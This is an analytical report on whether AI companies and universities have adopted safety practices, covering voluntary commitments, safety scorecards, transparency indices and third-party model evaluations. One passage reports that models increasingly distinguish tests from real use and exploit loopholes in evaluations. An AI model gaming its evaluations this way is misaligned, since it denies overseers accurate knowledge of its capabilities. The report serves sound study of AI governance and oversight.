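# Are AI Companies and Universities Changing Their Safety Norms? The Evidence on Adoption

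## What counts as a changed norm, and how adoption can be measured

AI safety norms are the practices that people who build and study AI expect of one another to keep their systems from causing harm. They include testing a model before release, guarding it against theft, reporting faults to its makers, and considering how a method could be misused before publishing it. Since the late 2010s, researchers and governments have pressed AI companies and universities to adopt such practices, several of which computer-security engineers already followed. Many companies have responded with public promises and written policies. It is less clear how much anyone's conduct has changed, partly because much of it takes place inside private firms.

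A norm is a practice that members of a group expect of one another, and whose breach draws criticism or a penalty. *Social Norms* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes social norms, which rest on shared expectations about what people should do, from regular patterns of behaviour. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, for example, but this is not a social norm because they would do so whatever their neighbours did. Stated attitudes are also a poor guide to norms, since several field studies have found people acting against the views they profess. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm when they believe that others will follow it and that others think it right to do so.

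Adoption means putting a practice into regular use, not just endorsing it or writing it into a policy. A company can adopt a practice without a norm, as when it secures its models purely to stop competitors from copying them. A group can also hold a norm that its members evade. The same encyclopedia entry cites a 1972 study of the Ik people, in which starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could claim a share of the catch. Similarly, if a company makes excuses for skipping a safety test, that is some evidence that it knew others expected the test.

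### Where the demands came from

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) urged AI researchers to consider how others might misuse their work and to learn from computer security. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, and three of its 26 authors were at OpenAI. It recommended red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave so that its developers can fix the weakness. It also raised the question of whether AI needed its own version of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the computer-security practice of reporting a weakness privately to those who can fix it before making it public. In AI, what needs reporting may be broader than a software bug. A flaw, as the term is now commonly used in this debate, is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows someone to violate a safety, security or other policy.

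The report presented most of its other proposals, such as risk assessment before publication, ethics education and protection for whistleblowers, as questions for further study. Researchers can therefore use it to check whether organizations adopted its ideas, but hardly to judge whether they complied with it.

A year later OpenAI applied some of this caution to its own model, GPT-2, which writes paragraphs of text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the release. In February 2019 the company released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and held back the larger ones for fear they could be used for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It released bigger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Meanwhile,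 four academic partners studied the model under special access. The staff who watched for misuse found little, but they mostly monitored public forums and conceded that they could not easily see what states or skilled criminals were doing.

Brundage and his co-author Jack Clark had both worked on the 2018 report, so GPT-2 is stronger evidence that people followed their own advice than that the advice spread. The same account includes better signs of spread. Researchers at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington released a comparable model, GROVER, in steps. A student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2 decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University, however, published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Staged release can also fail because the model leaks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*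 (2023) reports that Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the model weights leaked 12 days later. Anyone who copies the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model, can run the model without its owner.

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight promises from seven leading AI companies to test, secure and report on their new models. These were voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law enforces. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The companies promised to carry out internal and external red teaming, protect unreleased weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They also promised bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, or similar prizes. The remaining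 promises were to share information, label AI-generated content, research risks to society, and use AI against problems such as climate change.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, trace how the list of signatories grew to 16 companies, with eight joining in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They also record a change in which models the commitments covered. The model-specific promises made in July 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, so a company behind the leaders could have kept releasing models with few obligations. For the September signatories, the comparison was with each company's own most advanced model.

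At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments secured further promises from 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The companies also made a pause pledge, promising to stop developing or releasing a model if adequate safeguards are missing. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), in the extreme they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already listed readiness to pause among good practices. All of this applied to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models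 among the most capable of their time.

### Four levels of evidence

A company can promise to let outsiders test its models before release without routinely doing so. Such a test is a third-party evaluation, in which people outside the company examine its models or practices.

Public statements are the weakest evidence that a norm has changed. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, for example, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Such a statement reflects what a company thinks its audience wants to hear. This has some bearing on norms because it suggests that the audience has expectations, but it is almost no evidence of how the company behaves.

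A written policy is better evidence if it specifies who tests, when they get access, for how long, and what the company does if they find something bad. Many policies are less specific. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of three companies' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, found that all three expressed an intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards. That wording doesn't commit them to having such oversight. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the copy held by AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a company could comply by explaining that outsiders take no part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers' frameworks, found the commitments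 so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

The next sign of adoption is a practice that people outside the company can observe. Evidence of outside testing might be a report by the testers, or a system card (the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards) that names the testers and gives their findings. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four developers had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the access promised at the Bletchley summit nearly six months earlier. This does not show what the developers did later.

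Even a publicly visible practice may lose its value. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company could therefore invite the same testers every year and learn less each time. Evidence that a company has adopted a practice doesn't show that the practice makes anyone safer, which needs separate evidence.

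The strongest evidence is a practice that a company keeps up even when it costs money or delays a release. Suppose a model is ready, a rival is about to release one, and the outside testers ask for two more weeks. If the company waits, and does so again the next time, it has kept the practice under the pressure most likely to make it stop. The GPT-2 release is fairly close to this kind of evidence. OpenAI spent nine months on it and negotiated extensively with its partners over their agreements. But this was a single release on a timetable that OpenAI set for itself, and Solaiman and colleagues themselves concluded that it had not produced a standard way of sharing models. A company also doesn't have to move through the levels in order. OpenAI gave outsiders early access to GPT-2 years before the Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks.

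### Why companies and universities need different measures

An AI company decides who may use its model, which employees can access the weights, and when the model is released, so researchers can look for evidence of those decisions and compare them with what the company promised.

Universities rarely own a frontier model. They exert influence through what their researchers publish, what their students learn, and how closely they examine others' claims. No university appears among the signatories of the White House commitments or on the original Seoul list, so there are no equivalent promises to check. Decisions at universities are also less centralized. The students in Munich and at Brown faced much the same question about GPT-2 and answered it in opposite ways, and no university management seems to have decided for either. It therefore makes more sense to measure universities by proportions,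 such as the share of papers on safety or the share that carry an impact statement, a passage on the work's possible consequences for society. Course requirements and ethics reviews could also provide evidence, though none of these measures would reveal much about how well a company protects its model weights.

Independent scrutiny is the hardest of the university's roles to measure, because it often depends on a company's permission. Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended outside audits during a staged release, and suggested that a neutral party decide who gets early access. Otherwise, auditors might appear to risk losing access if they shared unflattering results. A long list of partnerships between a company and universities could therefore include many researchers who scrutinize the company closely, or many who hold back criticism.

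### Secrecy, selective disclosure and other explanations

Some secrecy is reasonable. A company that published every detail of how it protects its weights would help thieves, and the Seoul signatories may withhold information whose release would increase risk or give away too much of commercial value. Only one of the eight White House promises committed companies to public reporting. Wang and colleagues scored companies on public documents, so a zero meant that their search had found no sufficient documentation, not that the company had done nothing. Outsiders can see whether a firm runs a bug bounty but not whether it has a programme to catch disloyal employees, so a simple comparison will make bug bounties look better established than they may be.

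Selective disclosure is a different problem, in which the public gets information but the company chooses what to release. Wang and colleagues used only material that companies had deliberately released, leaving out leaks and press reports. They argue that this is fairer because each company controls its own score. It also favours firms that are good at publishing over firms that are good only at the work itself. The GPT-2 record has the same weakness because OpenAI wrote the main account of its own release, although researchers at two of the partner institutions contributed appendices. Letting testers publish whatever they find would partly remedy this, as would commitments that specify in advance what a company must disclose.

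Even when a practice has clearly become common, the reason may have little to do with a norm. Companies have commercial reasons to protect weights, which the White House text describes as core intellectual property. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that a lab might cite misuse to justify secrecy when its real motive was competition. Publicity can also be a motive, and a company that releases a framework just before a summit may be responding to the deadline. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and describe most risk management as voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into legal requirements. In those jurisdictions, a company may publish a framework simply to comply.

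Nobody can observe what companies would have done without the White House commitments, and Wang and colleagues give this as one reason for better reporting. They suggest that signatories publish an account of their actions six months after making their commitments. Without such reports, dates are useful evidence, because a practice that began before a law required it, or that continues where no law applies, is harder to attribute to compliance. The cost of a practice is also useful evidence, within limits, since a firm may pay for outside tests every year because its largest customers insist on them.

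## Company promises scored against public records

To score a company's promises, researchers break each one into small questions, look for the answers in published documents and add up the results. They must decide what a promise required, what counts as evidence, how much evidence is enough, and whether some questions matter more than others, so two careful teams could give the same company quite different scores.

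### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, with two to seven for each commitment. One commitment included a general promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research, advance privacy and protect children, which they split into four indicators. For the indicator on trust and safety teams, they required a named team and some sign in the company's documents that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection qualified.

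Two of the four researchers independently scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, marking each indicator one or zero based on evidence published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and all four then discussed the other 117. The paper describes the 75.6% rate as substantial agreement, although two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' documents.

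The average score was 52% in the published abstract by Wang and colleagues and 53% in another version of the paper, a difference of about five judgements out of 480. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had signed only in July 2024, about five months before the cut-off.

All 16 companies got a point for reporting what their models could do, which they have commercial reasons to advertise. They also all got a point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for every kind of risk the White House listed. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of any commitment,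 at 17%.

The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated content, but it is misleading because Wang and colleagues gave the points to several companies that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. There were four such points, as many as Apple earned in total. Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

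The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In other cases the researchers were stricter than the companies. Salesforce counted its bug bounty towards its promise on outside reporting, but it received no credit because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta claimed to have shared information by publishing it, but the researchers wanted evidence of sharing beyond what was already public.

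Companies that signed earlier scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The gap was larger between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, and non-members. The six members averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

These two comparisons involve almost the same companies. All six Forum members signed in July 2023, and the only other company that signed then was Inflection, which scored 37%. That score is similar to those of the later signatories, which suggests that signing early was not enough, though Inflection is only one company. Forum membership also counted directly toward the score, because the researchers accepted it as evidence that a company belonged to a group sharing information about risks. But that indicator is worth only about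 three percentage points, so it explains little of the 34-point gap. The members are also mostly large companies at or near the frontier, with more to report and more staff to report it. The Forum may have improved its members' conduct, or companies that already did these things may have founded and joined it.

An earlier check reached broadly similar conclusions. According to Wang and colleagues, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. She found signs of progress on red teaming and watermarking, but less progress on sharing information or outside reporting. Both checks were done only once, so neither can show whether a company got better or worse over time.

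### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, has graded companies repeatedly. Unlike Wang and colleagues, it asks a panel of outside experts to judge companies against standards of good practice, whether or not the companies promised to meet them. A low grade therefore does not necessarily mean that a company broke a promise.

The Future of Life Institute has published its AI Safety Index four times, once in 2024, twice in 2025 and once in July 2026. The number of companies assessed rose by one with each edition, from six to nine, and the review panels had seven, six, eight and seven members. For the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), the panel assessed companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

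The institute's staff compile a grading sheet for each of six domains that lists the facts about every company by indicator. "Current harms" includes results on safety benchmarks and how companies respond to incidents, while "existential safety" covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers then give each company one letter grade for each domain they review, weighting the indicators as they like. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

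| Company | Overall, Summer 2026 | Overall, Winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ (2.67) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ (2.31) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C (2.08) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
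| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D (1.10) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D (1.12) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- (0.98) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D (1.17) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D (1.02) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The domain letter grades in the table are from the Summer 2026 edition. The earlier overall scores come from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

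The letter grades correspond to numbers on the US university scale, where an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, and so on down to 0 for an F. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. Anthropic's six grades are therefore worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. Their average is 2.55, but the published score is 2.66.

The likely explanation is rounding. The published score comes from the reviewers' own grades, and each domain letter only approximates their average. The institute also seems to round down, since Anthropic's overall 2.66 gets a C+ (2.3) even though it is much closer to a B- (2.7). If the institute rounds domain grades the same way, a company can lose up to almost 0.4 in a domain with a passing letter and up to almost 0.7 in one with an F. The same calculation gives a figure below the published score for all nine companies, as expected if the letters always round down.

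The text of the Summer 2026 edition doesn't always match its table. The summary of findings says that no company exceeds a C- for existential safety, which suggests that at least one got a C-, but the highest grade in the table is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI. The text also gives OpenAI a C+ overall, while the table gives it a C. Both list a score of 2.28, which is a C on the institute's scale.

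### Does a changed grade mean changed conduct?

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between the two latest editions because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the 2.3 cutoff for a C+. If five reviewers grade a domain, one reviewer lowering a company's grade by a full letter reduces its overall score by about 0.03, which could account for the whole change. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

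The panel also changed, with six of the eight Winter 2025 reviewers returning and Robert Trager of the University of Oxford joining. Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower than before. In risk assessment, six of the eight fell, and Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud all dropped to an F. These three may all have become less careful in the same seven months, but a stricter panel or newer flagship models with thinner documentation would have produced the same pattern.

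Both new indicators are in the current harms domain. One covers major safety incidents and the company's response, and the other covers military use of AI. A company's grade could therefore change because of things it was already doing in 2025. Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from C+ to B-, even though the reviewers criticised its military work. Reviewers can weight the indicators as they like, so readers can't tell from the grade how much that criticism counted.

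The grades for safety frameworks show more clearly why readers shouldn't infer too much from a grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cited the index as evidence that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's safety framework grade rose from C+ to B- in that edition, with reviewers praising its detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review. A company can withdraw an important promise and still get a better grade if the rest of its framework improves, so readers have to check the reviewers' comments to learn what happened to the promise.

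Some of the change in grades between editions comes from whether companies answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute emailed companies 35 questions about matters they rarely disclose, including how staff can report concerns and what financial ties they have with their outside testers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Meta had not replied for the previous edition, while xAI had replied then but did not this time. Replying is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, where Meta's grade rose from D- to D+ and xAI's fell from C to D. The questionnaire can't explain all of these changes, but the part it does explain reflects cooperation with the institute and not necessarily how safely either company builds its models.

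Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute lists this statement among its own projects. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the Winter 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025). A company could have good safety practices and still oppose such a ban, so the index measures agreement with the institute's policy goals as well as companies' practices. With 37 indicators, the effect on the grades is probably small.

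### What the index found about whistleblowing

The details behind the grades are often better evidence of adoption than the grades. In the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic had described its whistleblowing policy in more detail and promised to publish it soon. By the next edition, the company had published the policy. Anyone can check this, and it does not depend on how strict the panel was.

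The index's three whistleblowing indicators cover how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether staff can raise concerns safely in practice. The last relies on past incidents, how leaders behave and third-party evidence. Of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 edition, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Meta and Google DeepMind had either given the institute some details or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The better policies gave staff several ways to report concerns and covered AI-specific matters, including breaches of the company's safety framework. But even the leading companies scored at or near zero for how they investigate reports and check that the system works.

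A good policy also did not guarantee that staff were treated well. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud were inconsistent with their policies. Meta's record was the worst, because it had enforced an agreement that forbade criticism of the company. There was little evidence about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found almost nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. The second view seems too generous, since there may be no reported cases because staff have no channel for raising concerns or are afraid to use it.

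### Limits of the index, and the case of open models

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several limitations. Companies control most of the evidence, so reviewers often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or merely says little about them. The institute can't check companies' claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Safety culture is hard to document and may count for too little in the grades. The benchmarks for current harms leave out many real ones, such as self-harm linked to chatbots and effects on education. Letting experts weight the evidence themselves also makes the grades less consistent.

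Companies that release open models, which anyone can download and run, might object that the index was not designed for them. Mistral, which releases many of its models this way, came last in Summer 2026. One indicator is whether a provider prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a company cannot control once it has published the weights. In the Winter 2025 edition, the institute also recommended that Meta be more cautious about releasing weights. A company that releases open models because it thinks this makes AI safer, for example by letting more researchers study them, would get little credit for doing so.

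This objection explains only a small part of Mistral's result. A company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities and set up a whistleblowing channel. Meta has released open models and has published a framework. It is also not obviously unfair to mark a company down because users can remove its safeguards, since that is a risk even if the benefits of openness outweigh it.

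Mistral's last place also depends on which companies were graded. The institute mainly selects companies with the most capable models, but it requires at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It left out many developers with less capable models, so Mistral ranked last of nine companies but is not necessarily the least careful developer in the world.

### Chinese developers and Chinese regulation

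None of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments was Chinese. The AI Safety Index includes three Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Its scores can easily be unfair to them because much of the index rewards voluntary commitments and published policies, which are common in the United States, while companies in China answer mainly to regulators. Binding rules require them to register algorithms, carry out security assessments before releasing a service, label AI-generated content and keep records of training data. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service or remove it from app stores.

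Even voluntary standards can be hard for companies to ignore. One national standard sets out how to carry out the security assessment that the binding rules require, and regulators refer to it when judging compliance. Companies also often prepare early for draft rules, although these have no legal force. A company gets little credit on a scorecard based on public documents for an assessment it gives to a regulator, even if the assessment took more work than a published policy would have. To help with this, the institute gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain.

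According to the institute, however, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI or specifies how companies should assess them, although the government has signalled that it intends to set standards. A company can therefore comply with Chinese law without testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon. Reviewers criticised the three companies for leaving existential safety entirely to the government, and one reviewer called this "complete passivity". The criticism seems fair as long as the government has no detailed requirements for existential safety.

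Reviewers considered Z.ai more transparent than Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and it answered the questionnaire in both of the latest editions. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute had credited it with letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship. Alibaba Cloud did better on safety benchmarks than reviewers expected, and it had contributed to China's binding watermarking standards. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- for current harms, above Meta, xAI and Mistral. They may do relatively well in this domain because it depends more on how models behave than on what companies publish about themselves. DeepSeek got a D- there, so China's rules alone do not explain its low score.

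### Did the Seoul signatories publish their frameworks?

The Seoul signatories' promise to publish safety frameworks is unusually easy to check because it had a deadline in early 2025. Seven of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 index were original signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The Future of Life Institute found published frameworks from five of them. Mistral and Z.ai had none in June 2026, more than a year after the deadline. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also had none, but they were not original signatories.

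Five out of seven is a better record than the average score on the White House commitments, probably because publishing a document by a certain date is more specific and easier to check than a promise to "protect children." The five frameworks are also evidence that companies will write down rules for dangerous capabilities, at least in some form, when governments ask them to.

The deadline did not ensure that the frameworks would be good. According to the index, they rarely contain numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't easily tell what test result would oblige a company to do more. It is also often unclear who makes the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and xAI's framework does not name a body with the authority to decide. A threshold may make little difference if nobody in particular has to act when a model crosses it.

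SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates these frameworks in more depth and last updated its ratings in July 2026. It examines how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and turns them into thresholds, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, but its own panel assigns the grades. If the two organisations rank companies in the same order, this is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide, because a mistake or omission in SaferAI's evidence could affect both.

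### Transparency scores, and where the rankings agree

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, measures how much companies disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power and effects after release. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, summarises the 2025 edition. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

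Part of that fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added indicators on data acquisition, usage data, and monitoring after release. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and xAI got only 14 points. Adding low-scoring companies lowers the average even if every other company discloses as much as before. The researchers mention the change of criteria when they compare the two years. Showing that companies had become more secretive would require scoring the same companies on the same questions in both years.

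IBM scored highest, with 95 points, and Midjourney and xAI tied for last. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Companies that released open models did not always disclose how they made them, and Exame names DeepSeek and Meta as developers of open models with low scores. Signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tended to score slightly higher. The code may encourage disclosure, or companies already willing to disclose may have been more likely to sign.

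The rankings agree most about the low scorers: xAI and DeepSeek do badly in both the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were the top three on the White House commitments and also lead the AI Safety Index, although Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI there. Meta is behind these three in both. Microsoft came fourth on the White House commitments but does not appear in the latest AI Safety Index. These scorecards cover different periods and use different judges, so their agreement is some evidence that the rankings are accurate. But they rely on much of the same kind of evidence, and a company that documents its work well will tend to do well on both.

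A company can be very open about its data and its models' limitations without giving any public sign of red teaming, which means trying to make the models misbehave. IBM, for example, has by far the highest transparency score of any company mentioned here but scored only 53% on the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues gave it six of the seven points for public reporting and none of the three for red teaming. The two studies looked at different years, and IBM may have tested its models without saying so publicly.

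## Outside testing, and what companies do with the results

A company can truthfully say that outsiders test its models even if the outsiders run few of the tests, get only a few days, and never learn what the company did with their findings.

### Who tests the models?

Most of the tests that companies report are their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that did it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card, and some of these outside organisations appear in several developers' cards.

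This count gives a two-day check the same weight as a long investigation. It also covers only the tests that a company chose to cite, so a company that left its outside testers out of its system card would seem to have used none. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies sometimes don't name the evaluators they use.

Outside testing looks routine at OpenAI, at least, though the evidence here does not show how good the tests were. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists four evaluations in partnership with OpenAI between April 2025 and June 2026, and another with Anthropic in September 2026. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the US and UK government institutes for AI safety, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3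 model as well as the final candidates for release.

Outsiders play a larger part in studying AI's effects on society. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares 186 reports that developers published when releasing their models with evaluations published later. The preprint covers 183 later sources, mostly by third parties, while the ICML version covers 248 third-party sources. The researchers scored each source on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, differences in performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content.

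According to the summary statistics in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, half of the developers' 186 release reports had nothing on sensitive content, 67% had nothing on bias, and 83% had nothing on privacy. For data and moderation labour, the figure was 92%, and no third-party source covered the topic either. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they can't easily find out who labelled its training data or what those people earned. Developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact had also declined over time.

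Reuel and colleagues interviewed developers to find out why. They found that these disclosures often lose priority unless they help a product win users or regulation requires them. This suggests that reporting on social impacts is not yet a norm among developers.

The comparison between developers and outsiders favors the outsiders. The researchers included developers' release reports whatever they covered, but found third-party papers by searching for the seven topics, so those papers were bound to cover them more. This doesn't affect the figures on what developers left out. The researchers also excluded joint evaluations by groups such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute from their counts, because these mostly cover other subjects, such as biosecurity. The study is therefore a poor guide to how well companies and outsiders test for extreme risks.

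### Who pays the testers, and who approves their reports?

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that outside evaluators tend to share a small set of charitable, corporate and government funders, and that the funding is more concentrated than chance would explain. Some developers fund evaluators who help assess their models. An evaluator with few possible funders has a reason not to upset any of them. The paper covers only disclosed ties, so there may be others.

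Refusing payment doesn't make a tester fully independent. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR takes no payment from AI companies other than free use of their products, but has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a conflict of interest policy. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to embed evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture, which has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other firms.

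Some of these ties are hard to avoid. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear power, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies before. A tester with no connections might not know enough to do the job, so it is probably more realistic to ask testers to disclose their ties than to expect them to have none.

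Testers also depend on companies for time. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test its Astra model before release and reduced the scope of its assessment, but got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

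Companies also sometimes control what testers publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its account of the results. But according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report without requiring it to seek their approval. METR noted that the published version still omitted some supporting context without marking each gap.

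*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also warns about exit clauses, which let a developer block publication of adverse findings altogether. Such a clause may persuade a reluctant company to take part. But if many contracts had one, the public would mostly see results that companies didn't mind publishing.

Testers' access to models has improved in at least one case. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that outsiders mostly tested models after companies had added safeguards. The testers could not independently confirm what a model could do without those safeguards, which matters if someone later removes the safeguards or steals the model weights. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol to test, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It also gave METR the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a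 problem before answering.

### The Belfer Center study

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines whether companies act on the risks that outsiders find. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports, then narrowed them down.

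| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of those, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings without a qualifying company response | 154 (86%) |

The researchers narrowed the 1,120 to 211 by requiring an adverse finding, which excluded tests in which a model behaved well. The finding also had to be empirical, which excluded purely theoretical warnings, and it had to concern a model or developer that readers could identify. The UK institute, for example, once published anonymised results for four leading models, so nobody could check whether a particular company had responded to them.

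The problem also had to count as a possible safety hazard under frontier developers' own public safety frameworks. This is fair to the companies because it tests them on risks that developers say they take seriously. It also leaves out many harms. The frameworks concentrate on dangerous capabilities, so most findings about bias or working conditions would probably not qualify.

The researchers defined criteria for significant risk in advance, and 179 of the 211 findings met them. Otherwise, they could have chosen criteria that favoured findings they already knew companies had ignored.

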